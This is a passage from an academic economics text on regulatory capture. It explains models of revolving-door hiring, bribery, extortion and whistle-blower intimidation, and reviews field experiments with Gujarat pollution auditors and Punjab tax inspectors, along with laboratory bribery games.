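Moving officials around ought to break up unwritten deals, but it may not if their successors can see how the company treated them. If everyone knows that an official will leave in December, the company has no reason to reward her last favour, so she has no reason to do it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier favour, and the whole arrangement can collapse. But the company will still have to deal with her successors, so it may reward even her last favour to show them that it keeps its side of a deal.

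### Hiring lenient regulators in the open

Brezis and Weiss (1997) described a well-paid later job as an implicit bribe, useful where open bribes are unsafe. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that the job has a further advantage for the firm, because other regulators can see it.

In an invented example of the model, a firm develops a product every year that is worth 20 to it. Half the products are unsafe and would do damage of 30. Each year a new expert joins the agency, examines the product and then leaves. If the product is unsafe, she finds proof, and in half of these cases she can hide it. Hiding it is as bad for her as losing 2. The agency approves every product unless it sees proof of danger.

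With honest experts, the firm gets approval in half of all years. If experts hide proof whenever they can, it gets approval in three years out of four, which is worth an extra 5 a year on average. So the firm hires the experts who gave it clean reports and pays them a premium of x over what they could earn elsewhere. It can't tell whether a clean report means that the product is safe or that the expert hid proof, so it has to pay the premium after every clean report. If it ever fails to, later experts expect no reward for leniency and report honestly.

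Suppose again that the firm values next year's money at 80% of this year's. A steady yearly gain that starts next year is then worth four times its annual amount today. The firm will keep paying as long as

x ≤ 4 × (5 − 0.75x),

which gives x ≤ 5. In general, the largest premium that experts will believe is

δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη),

where δ is the value of next year's money relative to this year's, q the chance that a product is unsafe, η the chance that the expert cannot hide the proof, and G the value of an approval. An expert needs only 2 to make up for the discomfort of hiding proof, so a promise of 2 is easily credible. If δ were 0.3, the limit would be about 1.6 and no expert would be lenient. A low δ can also stand for a firm that seldom deals with the agency.

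If the firm replaces the premium with a secret bribe, next year's expert can see that her predecessor gave a clean report, but not whether she received anything for it. The firm's reputation is the same whether it pays or not, so it does not pay, and no expert expects it to. Experts could tell their successors about a bribe, but admitting to one is dangerous, and in the model the arrangement fails if sending the message leaves the sender even slightly worse off. An expensive car would reveal the bribe to investigators as well as successors. A job is just as visible, but the firm can tell a court that it hired the expert for her skills.

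The firm and the expert don't need to discuss a future job or its salary, because she has seen where her predecessors went, and people in the industry can usually guess a salary from a job title. Protection for whistle-blowers does little good if there was no conversation to report.

The government could pay experts a bonus for proof of danger. Since the firm can promise up to 5 and hiding proof costs the expert 2, a bonus of 3 is enough. The government could also ban all experts from working in the industry after they leave, or ban only those who gave a clean report. De Chiara and Schwarz favour the second rule, a *conditional ban*, because it removes the reward for leniency but lets the industry use the skills of experts who reported proof. If those skills are worth 2 to the firm, the average yearly losses, relative to a system where all experts are honest and free to move, are as follows.

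| Policy | Loss if λ = 1/3 | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate capture | 3 | 3 |
| Bonus of 3 for proof of danger | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ban on all experts | 2 | 2 |
| Ban only after a clean report | 1 | 1 |

The bonus is best when public money is cheap to raise, and the conditional ban is best when it is expensive. The ban also becomes more attractive relative to the bonus as the firm becomes more patient, because a patient firm can promise more and the government's bonus has to match it. Many civil services cannot pay such bonuses. If no bonus is possible and the experts' skills are worth more than 6, the government's best option is to tolerate capture.

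US rules already include a similar ban, which stops procurement officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a time after awarding it a contract above a set value. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest extending the ban to patent examiners, who could not join law firms to which they had granted patents, and to the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. The ban would have to cover consultancies and think tanks too, or firms could pay through them. It would not work for prosecutors, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a sentence was lenient.

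The conditional ban also punishes honest experts who happened to examine safe products, and people who expect to lose good jobs because of it may demand higher pay to join the agency. But it gives an expert who has to work to find proof a reason to look for it, since finding proof allows her to take an industry job. A firm that badly wants to hire her may take less care over safety, because it can hire her only if she finds something wrong. If she could invent evidence, she might do so to get the job, so firms need a right of appeal to other experts.

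Many countries instead impose a *cooling-off period*, a delay before a former official may join the industry. The same reasoning implies that its length should depend on what the official reported. De Chiara and Schwarz doubt that one length could suit every agency, and show that a badly chosen length can leave the government, the firm and the experts all worse off.

Preventing one form of payment may encourage another. In an extension of the model, the firm can also commit to paying a bribe, but part of its value is lost before it reaches the expert. In the example, the firm uses bribes if more than 75 cents of each dollar reach the expert, and jobs otherwise. This is partly because bribes are then cheap, and partly because a firm that can fall back on bribes loses little by breaking a promise of a job, so experts would not believe the promise. De Chiara and Schwarz think this may explain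 why bribery is common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones, where enforcement is better and firms last longer.

### When the prospect of a job helps

The experts in this model have a fixed amount of skill. In Che's (1995) *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, the regulator decides how much to invest in skill. A regulator who hopes to join the industry has a reason to learn how it works, which can also make her better at regulating it. She may even regulate more aggressively, because finding what a firm has hidden shows others in the industry how good she is. The effect depends on firms wanting competence more than leniency. De Chiara and Schwarz's firm can reward leniency because it deals with the agency repeatedly, whereas Che's firm and regulator meet once.

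Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, found that repeated dealings between regulators and companies can increase investment. An electricity company cannot move a power station after building it, so it will build little if it expects the regulator to cut prices afterwards. In Salant's model, companies have hardly any incentive to invest if managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, since nobody stays on to reward or punish what the others did. Staggered terms and revolving doors can raise investment if each side responds to how the other has behaved before.

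So the trust that allows a firm to buy silence can also make it willing to build a power station. A ban on later jobs would weaken both kinds of cooperation, and theory alone cannot establish which matters more. (A later section covers the data on regulators' careers.)

### Bribery and extortion

In bribery, the firm pays the supervisor for a report that is more favourable than the truth. In *extortion*, the supervisor threatens to make a report that is harsher than the truth unless the firm pays. A police officer who lets a drunk driver go for 100 dollars has taken a bribe, while one who demands money from a sober driver by threatening to accuse him of drunk driving is extorting him. Rewards that discourage bribery can encourage extortion. An officer who earns a bonus for every driver she reports has less reason to take money from the drunk driver and more reason to threaten the sober one.

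In Laffont and Tirole's model the threat is empty. The official cannot invent evidence, and she earns nothing for reporting that she found none, so she would gain nothing by hiding evidence that favours the firm. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) changes one assumption by letting the supervisor forge evidence with the agent's help, though still not alone. For example, a police officer cannot easily fake a clean blood test without the driver, who can supply another sample.

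Suppose a careful worker gets a good result half the time and a careless one never does. After a poor result, the owner sends a supervisor, who discovers 80% of the time whether the worker took care. The owner would like to pay the worker 20 for proof of care and nothing if the supervisor finds nothing. But when she finds nothing, she and the worker can forge the proof and share the 20. The owner could stop this by paying the supervisor 20 for reporting that she found nothing. A supervisor with genuine proof of care could then earn 20 by hiding it, and could make the worker pay her to report it.

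The owner can prevent both abuses by paying the worker 20 even when the supervisor finds nothing. But careless workers benefit more from this rule. They always get a poor result, so the supervisor finds nothing in 20% of their cases, compared with 10% for careful workers.

Khalil and colleagues show that the owner does better by letting the two forge the proof. If they split the 20 equally, the worker keeps only 10 when the supervisor has found nothing:

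| | Careful worker's average pay after poor results | Careless worker's average pay after poor results | Advantage of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 for "nothing found" as well | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Tolerate forged proof | 9 | 2 | 7 |

With a careful worker, the owner spends 10 on average under either rule. The bribe works as a fine on workers who cannot prove that they took care, and carelessness leads to that situation more often. (The owner also has to offer the supervisor 20 for proof of carelessness, so that a worker she catches cannot buy her off, but never has to pay it if the worker is careful.)

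Extortion takes money from workers who took care, so it gives them less reason to be careful. In this model, the owner should never tolerate it. But Khalil and colleagues note that Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found cases in 2001 where tolerating extortion was best. Polinsky and Shavell's model had incorruptible outside enforcers, and extortion did little harm when there were few chances to frame innocent people.

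Extortion is also less of a danger when workers have other good jobs to go to, or when evidence is harder to suppress. Khalil and colleagues suggest that this is why extortion is a bigger problem in poor countries than in rich ones. They mention traffic-light cameras as one way to limit what an officer can threaten to report.

### When the agent threatens the supervisor

Agents can also make threats. A threat has a major advantage over a bribe because the agent has to carry it out only if it fails, instead of paying every time the bribe works.

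Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a monitor who knows about wrongdoing but cannot prove it. In an invented example, a plant manager gains 40 by dumping waste and loses 100 if investigators catch him. An employee has seen the dumping, and an investigation that follows her complaint would be worth 10 to her. The manager never learns whether she complained, but he sees investigators if they arrive.

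Suppose the environmental agency investigates every complaint and nothing else. The manager warns the employee that if investigators come, he will do her harm she would pay more than 10 to avoid. She keeps quiet, nobody comes, and he never has to act on the threat. He dumps the waste at no cost, while the agency hears no complaints and may believe all is well.

Now suppose the agency investigates 40% of the plants with a complaint and 20% of those without. The manager has committed to punishing the employee if investigators come, even if she said nothing. Silence therefore protects her less, and he has to threaten harm of 20 to keep her quiet. At that level, a complaint brings her 0.4 × (10 − 20) = −4 on average, and silence brings 0.2 × (−20) = −4.

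Suppose harming her this much costs the manager 100, because he loses a trained employee and has to fight a lawsuit. Keeping her quiet costs him 0.2 × (100 + 100) = 40 on average, and letting her complain costs 0.4 × 100 = 40. Both equal his gain from dumping, so he gains nothing overall by dumping.

The agency must also investigate plants without a complaint, so that an employee who complains can plausibly say the visit was routine. How plausible this is depends on the ratio between the investigation rates for plants with and without a complaint. The agency could achieve the same ratio by investigating every complaint and half of all other plants, but this would disturb many more honest plants. If it ignores some complaints, it needs fewer routine visits to keep the ratio the same.

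An agency would struggle to explain why it had ignored a complaint that turned out to be true, so Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building randomness into how it records complaints. An employee would complain by privately choosing a lottery with a 40% chance of recording "investigate" over one with a 20% chance. The agency would act on every "investigate" record without knowing which lottery she had chosen. It could still estimate how many people had complained. If 26% of the records were marked "investigate", about 30% of employees would have chosen the first lottery.

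The number of complaints at any one time does not show how much dumping there is, because employees may be frightened or malicious. Changes in the number can be informative if the agency raises both rates in the same proportion. The employee's excuse is then as believable as before, so she changes what she says about a plant only if the plant has changed its behaviour. If the agency doubles the rates from 10% and 20% to 20% and 40%, and the share of employees who complain falls from 30% to 10%, at least 20% of plants must have stopped dumping. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise an agency to make complaining safe first, and then to increase investigations until complaints fall.

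Chassang and Padró i Miquel give an example from British accounting. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed the accounts of listed companies opened investigations only in response to complaints, so a company under investigation could easily suspect its own auditor of having complained. The panel then began examining some companies every year whether or not anyone had complained. It received an average of 4 complaints a year between 1999 and 2004, and about 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. The timing fits the theory, but they call the case an anecdote and accept that the rise may have other explanations.

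Harsher punishment does not reliably make up for the danger of complaining. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models one potential abuser and several potential victims. If the punishment is very heavy, an abuser who has wronged one person has more reason to leave the others alone. Each victim therefore has reason to doubt that anyone else has a complaint, but wants to accuse only if others will. Accusations then provide almost no evidence of abuse, and abuse becomes common. One remedy in the model is lighter punishment.

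### When prevention costs too much

In Khalil and colleagues' model, the owner tolerates bribery because preventing it would invite extortion. The cost of rewards can be another reason, as in Kofman and Lawarrée's case, where the legislature cannot tell which officials are honest. When bribes lose half their value, tolerance is cheaper only if more than half the officials are honest. If bribes lose only a quarter of their value, the reward rises from 10 to 15, and the legislature keeps just 5 of the 20 it recovers. Tolerance is then cheaper as long as more than a quarter of officials are honest. Tolerating bribery can therefore make more sense when bribery is easy, because officials must be paid more to stay honest.

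*Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control* (Bac and Bag, 2005) describes a government that prefers a dishonest supervisor. In the model, a public official sells licences to unqualified applicants. If a supervisor or a journalist exposes him, he loses his job or goes to prison, which hurts him but brings the government no money. The government also has to give the supervisor a reason to investigate.

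Suppose the punishment is as bad for the official as losing 60, journalists expose him 20% of the time, and a supervisor who investigates has a 25% chance of catching him. If investigating costs her 10, she needs 40 for each case she finds to break even. The government could pay her that, but an official she has caught would pay her up to 48 to keep quiet, since her silence spares him the punishment 80% of the time. If she can get the full 48, she will investigate without any reward from the government. The official loses 48 to her and still faces an expected punishment of 12 because journalists may expose him, so he is no better off than if she had reported him.

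The scheme works because reports in this model are used mainly to punish. In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, the legislature needs the report to decide what to pay the company, and a bribe deprives it of that information. The scheme also requires that the official have enough money to pay and that the public accept supervisors who live on hush money.

All these deals take place after the supervisor has found something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add deals made before she looks, in which the agent pays her not to monitor. Suppose the electricity official has a 50% chance of finding proof, looking takes effort she values at 1, and bribes lose half their value in transfer. A reward of 10 is enough to stop her from hiding proof she already has. But if she agrees in advance not to look, she gives up an expected reward of only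 5 and saves 1 in effort. The company expects to save 10 if she doesn't look, so it can pay a bribe worth 5 to her, which leaves her 1 better off. To prevent this deal, the legislature has to raise the reward to 12. If her chance of finding proof were only 5%, the reward would have to be 30.

Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that the principal prevents such deals by widening the gap between the supervisor's pay for reporting evidence and her pay for reporting none. In their version of Tirole's model, the principal can ignore these deals when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. When monitoring is expensive and seldom finds anything, a supervisor may be easier to bribe before an inspection than after it. An external auditor would also have less to discover, because a supervisor who never inspected the firm has no evidence to hide.

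## Experiments with auditors, tax inspectors and bribes

A supervisor can collude with a firm by agreeing not to check for violations, which leaves no findings to hide. Many environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat seem to have done this. A proper audit of a textile plant in 2009 cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly 800 dollars). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing the terms on which these auditors worked would make them more honest.

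### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Gujarat's High Court created the environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year a highly polluting plant must hire a private auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board is the principal, the auditor is the supervisor and the plant is the agent. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so its fee can buy a favorable report without a secret bribe. An auditor known for leniency will get more work, like the lenient experts whom firms hire in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

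The rules included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, the Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

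| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |

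The colleges usually visited within a couple of weeks of the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. They never audited plants of this class themselves, so they had no clients in the sample to please. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Baliga's scheme for soft information also pays a supervisor for matching someone else's answer, but in that scheme the answer is the firm's.

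Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants audited under the usual rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

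The auditors reported a cluster of readings just below the limit, but the colleges did not find one. Such a cluster can arise without fraud, if plants clean up just enough to comply or the government sets the limit at what plants already emit, but then the colleges would have found it too. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing a safe number instead of adjusting a true one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

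The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with the 14% that the colleges found there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. So the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors, and an auditor's honesty depended heavily on who had hired her and who might check her work.

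### Cleaner plants, but not more legal ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

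Pollution could fall without more plants complying because the dirtiest plants were so far above the legal limit that they could make large cuts and still exceed it. One common measure of water pollution is the oxygen that microbes use up as they break down the waste. Its limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but plants whose wastewater received no further treatment averaged 191.

The Board's penalties explain why those plants made the cuts. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up fewer than 10% of its responses when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. The worst polluters were therefore almost the only plants with much to fear from honest reports. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress acts on any evidence the agency gives it, whereas Gujarat's Board acted forcefully on only some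 of the evidence it received.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely high readings at plants under the usual rules account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations and makes it only borderline significant. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

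### Which part of the reform worked?

The lottery gave each plant either all the new rules or none, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show what random assignment, central payment or re-measurement would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of them would achieve much. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep higher pay for themselves or pass it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

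Pay for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year and then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, while reports under the usual rules stayed flat. The jump is consistent with auditors reporting higher readings once they earned more for accuracy. But the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also reallocated auditors at the start of the second year, and they introduced the pay formula by showing auditors how it scored their first-year readings. New auditors or the feedback could account for part of the jump.

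The checks themselves may also have had an effect. When the colleges began re-measuring at plants under the usual rules, auditors became more accurate just after one of their clients there was checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Higher pay is a weaker explanation than the rise in fees suggests. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had previously invented her readings now had to spend about 26,000 on travel, samples and laboratory work. On these averages, honest work under the new rules paid her less than fraud had under the old ones. A high wage deters bribery when an auditor would lose substantial extra income if the Board removed her, and she had little to lose.

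Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures are far from definitive. In January 2015 the Board changed its rules. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the Board now assigns auditors at random and has their work double-checked. The experiment tested those two measures only together with central payment and, later, the accuracy bonus. It also lasted only two years, and the people who check the audits could in time start to collude with the auditors.

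### What inspectors know about where to look

During the audit experiment, the same Board took part in another experiment, on its own inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random instead of letting officials decide where to go. These plants complied only slightly more.

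The study suggests that the choice of plants explains this result, rather than a general failure of inspections. The Board punishes extreme violators hard, and the random visits found fewer of them than the visits officials had chosen themselves. To separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of the choice of plants, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits a year. In simulations, visits chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

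Tirole thought that impersonal rules waste what supervisors know, and this result puts a figure on the loss. A rule that inspectors must visit plants at random would stop them from taking bribes to stay away, but in Gujarat it would also have lost two thirds of the effect of each visit. The figure is for one agency and comes from simulations, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants. Officials may still have taken money to leave some plants alone, but on balance their choices were much better than chance.

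The Board's knowledge was still poor, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random assignment helped with auditors because it stopped plants, which wanted leniency, from choosing their own. It did not help with inspections, since officials had been using their discretion to find polluters.

### Paying tax collectors for tax

Auditors in Gujarat earned more for accurate reports. A government can also pay supervisors for reporting a particular finding, as Congress does in Laffont and Tirole's model when it rewards evidence that the firm is efficient. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) tested this approach with the property tax in Punjab, Pakistan.

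A formula sets the tax based on a property's size, location and use. The tax on a rented home is ten times that on one occupied by its owner, and the tax on a commercial property is three to six times that on a residential one. The province has 482 tax districts, called circles, each staffed by an inspector, a clerk and a constable. They keep the records by hand and few people check them, so an inspector can cut a bill to a tenth by recording a rented home as owner-occupied. Property owners said that someone with a property like theirs would pay about 2,000 rupees (20 dollars) a year in bribes, more than half of what they reported paying in tax.

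Suppose an owner owes 1,000 in tax and the inspector could let him off completely. The owner risks having his property sealed if he evades the tax, and that risk is as bad for him as losing 200, so he will pay a bribe of at most 800. The inspector risks punishment and dislikes cheating, which together are as bad for her as losing 200, so she will not take less than 200. If they split the difference, the bribe is 500.

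Now the government gives the inspector 30% of any tax she collects. Letting the owner off costs her another 300, so she will not accept a bribe of less than 500. Both can still gain from a bribe, but it rises to 650. The government collects no tax from this owner and pays the inspector no bonus, so the only effect of the scheme is that the owner pays her 150 more.

A shopkeeper who also owes 1,000 may have more to lose from a sealed property, say 550, so he will pay a bribe of at most 450. Without the bonus, he and the inspector settle on 325. With it, she wants at least 500, so they make no deal and he pays his tax.

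| | Lowest bribe she accepts | Highest bribe he pays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home owner, no bonus | 200 | 800 | Bribe of 500, no tax |
| Home owner, 30% bonus | 500 | 800 | Bribe of 650, no tax |
| Shopkeeper, no bonus | 200 | 450 | Bribe of 325, no tax |
| Shopkeeper, 30% bonus | 500 | 450 | No bribe, tax of 1,000 |

In general, if the bonus is a share r of the tax, and each rupee of evasion costs the owner a and the inspector b, they collude as long as

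r + a + b < 1.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress offers the supervisor a reward large enough to prevent any collusive deal with the firm. A smaller bonus would stop some deals and raise the bribe required for the rest. Khan and colleagues use this model to predict that performance pay for tax inspectors will lead some owners to pay more tax and others to pay larger bribes.

### What happened in Punjab

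The experiment covered every circle in the province. Public lotteries assigned 218 of them, with about 550 staff, to one of three bonus schemes, under which many staff doubled their salaries. Most of these circles joined in the first year and the others in the second. In the *revenue* scheme, a circle's team shared 20% to 40% of whatever it collected above a benchmark based on the circle's past revenue. The *revenue plus* scheme raised or lowered this bonus by three quarters of a salary, depending on how the circle ranked in an independent survey of taxpayer satisfaction and assessment accuracy. In the *flexible bonus* scheme, a committee of senior tax officials ranked the circles on wider criteria, some of them subjective.

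After two years, revenue had grown by 28% in the comparison circles and by 41% in the circles with bonuses.

| Scheme | Extra revenue after two years | Government's return on the bonuses in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 14% | 35% to 51% |
| Revenue plus | 10% | 14% to 28% |
| Flexible bonus | 6% (not statistically significant) | −14% to 0% |

The three schemes paid out similar sums, so extra income alone cannot explain why the simplest one collected the most. In the second year, another 70 circles received the same reports and meetings as circles in the revenue scheme but no money, and this had no significant effect on revenue.

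Almost all the extra money came from a small number of properties. The average circle with bonuses added or revalued 83 more properties than a comparison circle. Most of these were entered as new, and the new entries came to about 3% of the circle's taxable properties. Over half of them dated from before 2011, when the experiment began, and a third were more than five years old, so the inspectors had probably known about them all along. Inspectors with bonuses also said they worked no longer hours and spent less time in the field, which suggests that the bonuses led them to disclose information they already had.

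Most other owners paid no more tax, but they reported higher bribes. The going rate for a bribe on a property like theirs was about 594 rupees (32%) higher in circles with bonuses, and bribes were also more frequent. Owners of newly added or revalued properties paid much more tax and did not report this rise in bribes. These results match both halves of the prediction. Harder work by collectors could explain why they found more property, but not why owners who paid no extra tax had to pay larger bribes.

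The evidence on bribes is less solid than the evidence on revenue. The rise in the going rate is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Khan and colleagues asked people about bribes for similar properties, because people in a pilot would not say whether they had paid one themselves. An answer of 2,000 might therefore be the average over all owners or only over those who pay. The comparison with revalued properties has a further weakness. The lottery determined who received a bonus, but inspectors chose which properties to revalue, so the owners who stopped paying bribes were not selected at random.

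A bonus for collecting tax might also encourage extortion, with inspectors overcharging honest owners or threatening to do so. In Punjab, the official value of a typical property was about 19% below the researchers' own estimate, and the bonuses did not change this. Revalued properties were on average neither over- nor undertaxed, and taxpayers' satisfaction did not fall overall. Inspectors therefore seem more likely to have charged higher bribes for lowering tax bills than to have extorted owners, although recorded values would not reveal cases where an owner paid a bribe to avoid being overcharged.

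The revenue plus scheme rewarded accurate assessments, but its assessments were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those in the comparison circles. In Gujarat, where pay for accuracy was part of a package of reforms, reports improved greatly. One likely reason is that a false report had a greater chance of affecting pay in Gujarat, where the colleges re-measured one reading in five. The survey in Punjab covered about 25 properties in a circle of 2,000 to 10,000, so a single false assessment would rarely have changed anyone's bonus.

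Whether the Punjab reform succeeded depends on how one judges the bribes. Khan and colleagues treat a bribe as a transfer with no loss to society, and on that view the government's net gain measures the benefit. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the same payment is a cost because value is lost when it passes secretly to the official. An owner who pays the same inspector a third more for the same favour would probably not consider the reform a success either. Khan and colleagues suggest combining performance pay with audits and penalties for collusion, or using it for short periods when the government most needs information, such as during a general revaluation.

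### Bribery in the laboratory

Researchers did not directly observe a bribe in either field experiment. In a laboratory game, they can see every offer and answer, and change one rule at a time.

Roel van Veldhuizen varied the official's wage in *The influence of wages on public officials' corruptibility* (2013). Participants playing officials could accept a bribe and then choose between a neutral action and one that helped the briber at the expense of a charity. Once they had some experience of the game, officials on a low wage accepted 91% of bribes, and those on a high wage 38%. Further results suggested that, as the theory predicts, the wage might matter only with some monitoring. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from hospitals in Buenos Aires, where Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found in 2003 that higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when audits were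 reasonably likely.

In *Letting the briber go free*, published in 2014, Klaus Abbink and three colleagues varied the punishment of the person who pays. They studied bribes that officials demand for something the citizen is already entitled to. The economist Kaushik Basu had proposed in 2011 that the law should punish only the official in such cases, so that the citizen could safely report the demand. In the experiment, this rule could reduce corruption considerably. It worked less well when citizens had little to gain from reporting, or when officials could retaliate, a danger that Chassang and Padró i Miquel's scheme is meant to remove. The result does not carry over easily to regulatory capture, because a firm that buys an official's silence benefits from the bribe and so has less reason to report it than a citizen who is forced to pay for his own licence.

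In *Bribery: Behavioral Drivers of Distorted Decisions* (2019), Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen asked why bribes work when no court will enforce them. Two participants competed for a prize, and each could send money to the referee who picked the winner. Bribes distorted the referee's decision when she could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when she could keep both. So these referees did not feel obliged to return a favour once the money was theirs. A firm that expects officials to behave this way would pay them after the report rather than before, for example with a later job. A plant in Gujarat could similarly reward a lenient auditor by hiring her again. But the referees would not deal with the people who paid them again, whereas a regulator may deal with the same firm for years.

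### From responses to contracts

Participants in a laboratory also risk small sums and no prison sentence, so the 91% and 38% are not estimates of how many real officials would take a bribe. The direction in which behaviour changes does carry over. Field experiments with real officials and real money agree with the games that people who report on others respond strongly to who pays them, what they are paid for, and how likely they are to be checked.

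The theory's distinctive claims concern how the principal should respond to collusion. Laffont and Tirole predict that a legislature facing a corruptible agency will weaken the incentives of the regulated *firm*. None of these experiments changed a firm's contract to test whether the legislature did better. The Punjab study compared three bonus schemes and found that the simplest worked best, but a different percentage, or the same percentage with more checks, might have done better. A government would have to try a very large number of contracts to find the best one by experiment.

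The experiments are also limited by their short duration. Punjab set its benchmarks from revenue two to four years earlier and moved most inspectors every two or three years, so an inspector who collected more did not raise his own target by much. Under a permanent scheme with longer postings, he might collect less to keep his later targets low. In Gujarat, plants and colleges had two years to get to know each other, and Tirole argues that collusion depends on trust that takes longer to build. An experiment that followed whole agencies for decades would need dozens of agencies and a government willing to assign their rules at random.

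## What data on regulators and their careers show

If a legislature has designed its contracts well, researchers who look for collusion will find none. Officials report honestly and take no bribes, and the threat of collusion shows only in weak incentives and strict rules, which can also have other causes. In the invented example used earlier for Laffont and Tirole's model, incentives are weaker under an *incorruptible* agency where public money is costly to raise than under a corruptible one where it is cheap to raise. A researcher who compared two such countries could easily conclude that the incorruptible agency was the one at risk of capture.

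A lack of leniency is just as hard to interpret, because firms may never have tried to influence the officials, or rewards and rules may have kept the firms from succeeding.

Collusion is easier to observe where legislatures do not adopt the theory's remedies. Most American civil servants earn salaries from a fixed scale, and Congress does not pay them large rewards for evidence against a firm. If firms can obtain leniency by offering jobs or favours, some of that leniency should appear in these officials' decisions. Data on those decisions can test the theory's assumptions that officials respond to how much a firm has at stake, to what it can offer them, and to how much discretion they have. The data can't show whether a legislature has chosen the best contracts.

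### Overstaffed electricity companies

Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2007) studied 80 electricity distribution companies in Latin America, using data from 1994 to 2001. They found that companies employed more people to do the same job where government corruption was worse. Brazil was in the middle of the range for corruption, and its companies would have used 7% fewer workers if it had been as clean as Costa Rica (Rigoglioso 2007, *Research*, Stanford's business school). Dal Bó suggested that a manager might hire extra staff to make his own job easier and then persuade a regulator to let the company charge for them. But a company might also need extra staff to deal with officials who harass it, or to watch its own purchasing officers for theft.

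In *Do Infrastructure Reforms Reduce the Effect of Corruption?*, Wren-Lewis (2013) modelled the regulatory explanation, which concerns the firm's stake. Suppose a company needs 1,000 workers, but the public cannot tell whether it needs 1,200. A corrupt politician lets it charge for 1,200, and the company spends 40% of the extra money on staff, so it employs 1,080. An independent regulator who blocks half of these deals cuts the average excess from 80 workers to 40. Privatisation might also cut it to 40, because the owners take more of the extra money as profit. Customers would still be paying for 1,200 workers, however, so a leaner company is not always better for the public.

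Wren-Lewis tested the model on 153 companies in 18 countries between 1995 and 2007, comparing each company with itself over time. For a publicly owned company without an independent regulator, a rise in corruption of one standard deviation was associated with 19% more workers for the same output. An independent regulator reduced this effect by about two thirds, and private ownership reduced it by about 40%. The result for private ownership was weaker under other measures of corruption. The result for regulators depended largely on differences between countries and was no longer statistically significant once Wren-Lewis let the effect of creating a regulator vary by country.

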